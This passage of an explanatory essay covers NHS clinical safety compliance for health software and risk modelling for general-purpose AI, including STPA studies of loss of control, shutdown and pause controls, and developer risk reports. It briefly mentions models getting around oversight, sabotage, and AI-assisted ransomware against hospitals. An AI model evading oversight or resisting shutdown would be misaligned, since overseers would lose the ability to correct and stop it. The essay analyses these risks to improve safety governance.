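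Accident investigations cover a handful of organisations, but *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) examined how widely NHS organisations in England had followed the two standards for health software. In early 2025, the researchers sent freedom of information requests to 239 organisations, made up of hospital and other provider trusts, ambulance trusts, and the boards that plan regional services. Of these, 204 replied, and 178 reported how many digital tools they used, for a total of 14,747 deployments. A product used by ten hospitals counts as ten deployments, because each hospital has to do its own assessment.

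A deployment counted as fully assured if the organisation held both the maker's safety case report and its own. Not every organisation answered every question, so the percentages have different denominators:

| Documents held | Deployments | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reports | 1,612 | 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Only the maker's report | 746 | 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Only the organisation's report | 415 | 9,014 | 4.6% |
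| Neither report | 5,982 | 8,536 | 70.1% |

This is why the shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent. It is also why the paper's most striking claim, that more than 10,000 deployments lack documented assurance, is an extrapolation. The organisations reported 5,982 such deployments, and the larger figure assumes that the remaining deployments are similar. Those deployments could well be worse, since an organisation that can't answer the question probably doesn't keep good records.

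Trusts with many systems count most towards the 17.3 per cent figure. In the median organisation, 25.6 per cent of deployments were fully assured. Sixteen organisations had no fully assured systems, while thirteen had both reports for every system they used. One of those thirteen was a trust with 50 systems, so full compliance is possible for a fairly large organisation.

The organisations also disagreed about what to count. Some provider trusts reported only three digital tools, while one reported 1,115. One organisation included only its five core record systems. Oskrochi and colleagues interpret the standards broadly, including software for clerical work and purchasing as well as treatment. Later NHS guidance limits the standards to products that affect patients' care in real or near real time, so some of the missing reports may concern software that was very unlikely to harm anyone.

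The study covers digital tools of all kinds and has no separate figure for AI. It also leaves out general practices, so it can't show how many of them have assessed an AI scribe. It didn't measure harm or the quality of the reports. One hospital may have assessed a system and lost the paperwork, while another may have copied a template without thinking about its own patients. Two of the researchers declare that they sell clinical safety services, so they have an interest in concluding that hospitals need more of this work. However, the counts come from the organisations themselves, and most are unlikely to exaggerate their own failings.

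Some replies explained the gaps. One organisation reviewed its older systems only after a serious incident or when the software changed. Another had started its safety process in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades. A council of Clinical Safety Officers has defended a lighter approach to old systems, arguing that the risk is probably lower if they have run for years without trouble. This argument is stronger than it was for the Nimrod, because software doesn't wear out, but it holds only if somebody would have noticed any trouble. Oskrochi and colleagues mention an error in QRISK2, a calculator of heart disease risk, which affected more than 260,000 people over about seven years before anyone found or acted on it.

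### The review of the English standards

According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health organisations must "have regard to" the current versions of these standards. This is a weaker duty than the legal requirement to comply that Oskrochi and colleagues describe. Parliament has since provided for a duty to comply, in force from July 2025, and extended it to IT providers in February 2026. These powers are likely to apply to future versions of the standards.

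NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025 with manufacturers, care providers, Clinical Safety Officers and other experts. All the groups wanted risk management to stay mandatory and considered current compliance checks insufficient. People who work with the standards may be inclined to support them, but the groups included manufacturers, who bear much of the cost.

Every group said that the standards fail to cover the governance of AI. Other gaps were modern software development, in which a team releases small changes continually, and interactions between complex systems. NHS England itself says that the standards do not adequately address the new risks of AI, and its examples include ambient voice technology, which AI scribes use. The provider of the note-drafting tool could therefore satisfy the current standards and still have no agreed rule for what to do when the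 language model changes. The groups also favoured stricter requirements for high-risk products and more flexibility for others, which would let a hospital spend less time on its purchasing software.

NHS England ran a public consultation on the standards from 29 June to 11 September 2026, and planned to publish a summary of the responses with its proposals for revision. Oskrochi and colleagues want the new versions to include outside enforcement, a central database of makers' safety case reports, and more officers with dedicated time for the work. Enforcement alone could easily backfire if inspectors check only whether the documents exist, because hospitals could then raise the 17 per cent to 100 by copying templates. That would repeat the failure of the Nimrod's safety case on a national scale. To prevent this, someone would have to read a sample of the reports and test whether the controls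 in them work.

### What can accident reports show about cause?

Investigators can often establish how an accident happened and which safeguards were missing. Sometimes they can also test what would have happened otherwise, as Volvo did with its 20 simulations. It is much harder to show that a better assessment would have led the organisation to put the missing safeguard in place. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the Nimrod review as saying that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. That is a well-informed judgement, but the review's author, unlike the original analysts, knew where the fire had started.

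Accident reports also have no comparison group. Suppose investigators examine ten harmful software failures in English hospitals and find that seven of the systems had no documented assessment. About 70 per cent of all deployments in the survey had none either, so we would expect about seven in ten if assessments made no difference. To learn whether assessments help, researchers would also need to know about the systems that did not fail, and would have to allow for the possibility that hospitals assess their riskiest systems first.

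Investigators may also lack important records. When Leveson and Turner studied the Therac-25 accidents, they had no detailed information about how AECL managed its software development, and inferred most of it from letters and other sources. They caution against naming a single cause, because if software error alone were to blame, the only remedies would be perfect software or no software, and both are unrealistic. Their longer list of factors is more useful to an engineer, but it makes it harder to say how much the poor hazard analysis, or any other factor, contributed.

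### Bad practice or a bad method?

Despite his findings, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. Poor execution doesn't refute a method, and the three accidents fit this defence fairly well, because each involved what any textbook on these methods would count as a mistake. Uber had hardly any formal assessment to judge, AECL excluded the most important source of danger from its fault tree, and the Nimrod team left known risks open.

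However, this defence goes too far if it treats every accident that follows an assessment as proof that someone did the assessment badly, because then no accident could count against the method. Its supporters should therefore say in advance what good execution requires. For the note-drafting tool, they might require that clinicians take part, that every probability has evidence behind it, and that no serious hazard is unresolved when management accepts the risk. If the assessment met these conditions and the tool still injured far more patients than predicted, that would be evidence against the method.

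Organisations also have to use the method with the staff and time they have. If ordinary teams regularly turn safety cases into paperwork, this is a weakness of safety cases in practice, even if an expert team could do them well. Haddon-Cave thinks the worst safety cases were dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security. On that view, a team with no assessment might at least know that it should be careful. Uber's test programme counts against this idea, since the company had no formal safety plan and still removed the second person from the car.

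## Does the approach work for general-purpose AI models?

The provider of the note-drafting tool can assess it because the tool has one job. Another company supplied the language model inside it, and the same model may also write software, answer legal questions and carry out tasks online. That company has to assess a general-purpose model without knowing most of what people will use it for.

The company also has to consider harms much larger than a wrong dose, such as criminals using the model for cyberattacks. Another such harm is loss of control, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models describes as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

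### Which steps become harder?

Four features of these models cause most of the trouble:

| Feature | Step it disturbs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no single intended purpose | Setting the scope | A HAZOP team has no design intent to compare the output with |
| Developers discover some capabilities only after training | Finding hazards | The list of hazards may be out of date before release |
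| Capable adversaries try to misuse the model | Estimating probability | Attackers change their methods when one fails |
| The worst harms have never happened | Estimating risk and checking the estimate | There are no accident records to use |

In practice, developers may discover a model's capabilities late. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had suspected that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level it defines for cybersecurity, but confirmed this only after further tests. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

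The statistics used earlier are unreliable against adversaries. If a filter blocks 100 fraudulent emails in a row, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 per cent for its failure rate. But the rule assumes that every email has the same chance of getting through, which is false if the fraudster learns from the blocked emails and writes better ones.

Other industries have coped with some of these problems. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the probability of catastrophic reactor accidents by breaking them into smaller events that engineers could observe and combining the probabilities of those events. This works if analysts can say in advance how the system might fail, which is much harder for a model that people use for almost anything.

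### Joining scenarios to estimates

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that developers of advanced AI write out scenarios, each a chain of events from a hazard to a harm, and, as part of the same process, estimate how likely and how harmful each chain is. They find that most existing work does only one of these, or does both separately.

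Developers have relied more on capability thresholds. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development.

Touzet and colleagues object that a capability is a source of risk, not a risk itself. A hypothetical example shows what a capability score leaves out. Criminals break into the networks of small hospitals, lock the records and demand money, and a new AI model would help them.

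| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 300 |
| Share that get into the network | 10% | 15% |
| Share of those that lock the records | 20% | 25% |
| Average damage per successful attack | £1 million | £1 million |
| Expected damage a year | £4 million | £11.25 million |

The model adds £7.25 million a year. A test of its hacking skills could help to estimate the two percentages, but somebody has to convert the score into percentages. In one method that Touzet and colleagues describe, researchers show security experts the hardest tasks a model can solve and ask how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a given step. The test does not measure how many criminals will try or how much damage they will do.

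The table also helps with choosing controls. If hospitals halved the share of attempts that get into their networks, they would halve the damage. If the developer kept criminals from making the extra 100 attempts, the damage would fall by a third.

A developer can apply a threshold as soon as the test results are in, without guessing how many criminals there are. A threshold is a reasonable trigger for stronger safeguards, but it can't show whether those safeguards have made the risk small enough.

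A safety case cannot replace the scenarios either. People writing a safety case look for enough evidence to support a claim that the system is safe, so they can finish without mapping all the ways the system could cause harm. Touzet and colleagues would use the scenarios and estimates as evidence in the safety case.

### Two kinds of risk model

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this and reports on a workshop with 22 experts. Developers of both methods helped write the paper, so the comparison is informed but not independent.

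One method works much like the hospital example. Analysts choose representative scenarios, estimate the damage without AI from historical data, and then ask experts how much a model with given test scores would change each number. They enter ranges instead of single figures, and a computer draws values from the ranges thousands of times to produce a range for the annual damage.

The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show how some conditions affect the probability of others. For the hospitals, the conditions might include the model's skill, the attackers' resources and the strength of the defences. The network gives the probability that the damage exceeds a preset limit, and this probability could be used to trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

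Analysts using a network need a probability for every combination of the conditions that affect an outcome. Three yes-or-no conditions give 8 combinations, but ten give 1,024. A standard network also can't represent a loop, such as hospitals improving their defences and attackers changing tactics in response.

The experts broadly agreed that the field would need several models. Analysts choosing between controls need a model that describes the chain of events accurately, while a regulator enforcing a limit mainly needs one that makes clear whether the developer has crossed it.

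### What the experts left unresolved

Some participants doubted that more detailed models were worth building with such poor data, because the results can look more accurate than they are. The hospital example shows how quickly errors build up. Imagine that each of the four inputs in the last column could be up to three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the result could be about nine times too high or too low, so the damage could be anywhere from £1.25 million to about £100 million. If the inputs all err in the same direction, the factor is 81, and the range runs from about £140,000 to £900 million. (The factor of nine treats each range as covering 90 per cent of a log-normal distribution.)

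Most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, but an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the next. Analysts could estimate the correlation between each pair of inputs, but five inputs have 10 pairs and ten have 45, and each estimate would be another guess.

Rough numbers can still be useful for comparing controls. Halving break-ins prevents more damage than cutting attempts by a third, even if the £11.25 million total is badly wrong. For some decisions, Jackson and colleagues consider agreement on this ranking more important than agreement on the total.

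A regulator with a limit of £20 million could not use the same figure to approve the model, because the figure covers only one kind of attack on one kind of target and is at best a lower bound on the total damage. The experts had no objective test for when a set of scenarios is complete enough.

They also found no way to validate a risk model against outcomes. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes in these models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking individual inputs with trials in which some people attempt a task with an AI model's help and others without it.

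Even one such check could be expensive. By the rule of thumb used earlier, researchers would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 10 to 15 per cent. The volunteers might also be quite unlike real criminals.

Few experts understand both AI and the field at risk, so some researchers have asked language models for the estimates instead. This costs little, and in some studies the models' answers have correlated well with those of human experts. But the estimates then come from the same kind of system that is being assessed, which is a problem when there are no outcomes to check them against.

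Workshop participants did not settle how often to update a risk model, but they generally preferred to update it when the evidence changed, for example after the release of a much more capable AI model. Some wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outsiders to challenge them. The paper warns against letting the same organisation help a developer with its assessment and later audit it.

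### STPA and loss of control

Loss of control is even harder to quantify than cyberattacks, so some researchers have turned to STPA, which doesn't need probabilities. STPA also suits loss of control because it treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple system in which one controller acts on one process and receives feedback. It goes through the system's parts and lists ways AI could weaken control, such as when the controller has a wrong picture of the process or information arrives late. It then applies the list to an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

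Barrett and colleagues' work covers a system in operation, not its training. It doesn't fully address some of the cases that worry people most: groups of AI agents, systems that modify their own training, and situations where nobody in particular is in charge. It also leaves open whether the method would work for AI far more capable than today's.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) models something closer to current practice, a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. In its control structure, the safety and security staff, the software engineers and the agent are all controllers that act on the company's code. The engineers and the agent are also controlled themselves. The paper combines STPA with two related methods, one for finding gaps in written plans and one for studying how ordinary work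 varies.

They found three main kinds of gap:

| Kind of gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | Public documents describe a power to pause or restrict a system, but don't name who holds it |
| Timing | The safety staff give the right command to stop, but too late, because the information or the approval was slow |
| Gradual change | Staff grant exceptions one at a time, or the company upgrades the model but not the safeguards designed for the old one |

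Testing the model alone would not reveal any of these. The public documents also named someone who could expand a model's use, but nobody with equivalent authority to reduce it.

These are gaps in what companies publish. Carlucci and colleagues had no access to companies' internal records, so a named person may well have the power to pause without the public knowing. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, then reviewed the results themselves, which could narrow the search in the way Siddique describes. The findings are best treated as questions to ask a developer.

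### Who assesses, and who accepts the risk?

Developers of the most advanced models can use the EU code to meet their duties under the AI Act. The code requires them to model and estimate "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale ones such as loss of control. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and experts have not agreed on what they are. Each developer also defines and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk.

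OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the code and a similar Californian law. The framework applies mainly to models the company has released and to some internal uses where a model might get around oversight. It cites ISO 42001, the standard for AI management systems, as one of the standards that inform it.

OpenAI has since moved closer to traditional safety engineering. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

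In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff and public release. The company reviews each model before moving it to the next stage. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

An analyst using STPA might ask how long staff would take to notice a problem and decide to use that last control, because the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. If staff took 20 minutes to notice and 10 to decide, the 35 seconds would be only about 2 per cent of the total delay. OpenAI avoids the decision time in one case by stopping the job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

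Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Outsiders now contribute evidence too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

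The criteria are less settled. "Sufficiently minimised" leaves a lot to judgement, and a new capability can make a threshold's wording outdated. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considers its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. A company may have good reasons to rewrite its criteria just as its models reach them. But that is also when it has the most to gain from weakening them, so outsiders need to see what changed and why.

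Anthropic publishes reports that rate the risk from its own models. Carlucci and colleagues list several among their sources, including a February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and an April update on alignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview. A rating in words has the same weakness as the NHS's "possible". Readers can't tell how far "low" is from "moderate" unless the report explains what would have changed the rating.

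Touzet and colleagues suggest a different division of responsibility, which is included here for comparison:

| | Who assesses? | Against which criteria? | Who accepts the remaining risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The developer | Its own, which it must justify | The developer |
| OpenAI | Its staff and advisory group, with evidence from outside assessors | Capability thresholds and "sufficiently minimised" risk | Its leadership, overseen by a board committee |
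| Anthropic | The company, in its risk reports | Its own judgement of acceptable risk | The company |
| Touzet and colleagues | The developer, with an audit by independent experts | Limits that society sets in advance | The regulator, when it certifies the model |

In the first three rows, the developer accepts the risk on behalf of people who may never use its products. A hospital considering the note-drafting tool can do its own assessment and refuse it, but the hospitals in the cyberattack example have no such choice. This makes the case for an outside decision stronger here. A regulator would still need estimates good enough to compare with its limits, and at present it would have to get most of the information from the developer.

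### How much carries over?

Carlucci and colleagues report that STPA needed little adaptation. Fault trees and FMEA can also describe AI scenarios, and Touzet and colleagues give examples of each. They also discuss a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that splits the probability of harm into three parts: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse leads to harm. This split is similar to the P1 and P2 used for medical devices. Because data are lacking, assessors choose broad probability bands instead of exact values.

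The main objection is that numerical risk estimates for these models would be unreliable. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank the hazards they found, because estimating severity and likelihood from public information would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". For loss of control, they argue, analysts have no agreed way to divide the path to disaster into steps, no past catastrophes to count, and only immature tests of how models are inclined to behave.

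The objection is weaker for cyberattacks. Security specialists have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of reports on what attackers do. These give them a starting point for estimating risk, even if AI's contribution is uncertain.

People who favour estimates can also reply that a company has to decide whether to release a model even if it has no estimates. If it decides that the risk is acceptable, it is judging likelihood, and a written range is easier to challenge than an unstated guess. Touzet and colleagues accept that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise. A sensible compromise is to publish the range and the assumptions behind it, use them to compare controls, and not treat a figure below the limit as proof of safety.

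Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five use fixed guarantees as well as probabilities to guard against their worst accidents. An engineer might have to show, for instance, that a plant stays safe if any one pump fails, however unlikely that failure is. AI developers can't yet give a comparable guarantee for a language model, because its behaviour comes from training and not from a design that someone wrote and can check. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove.
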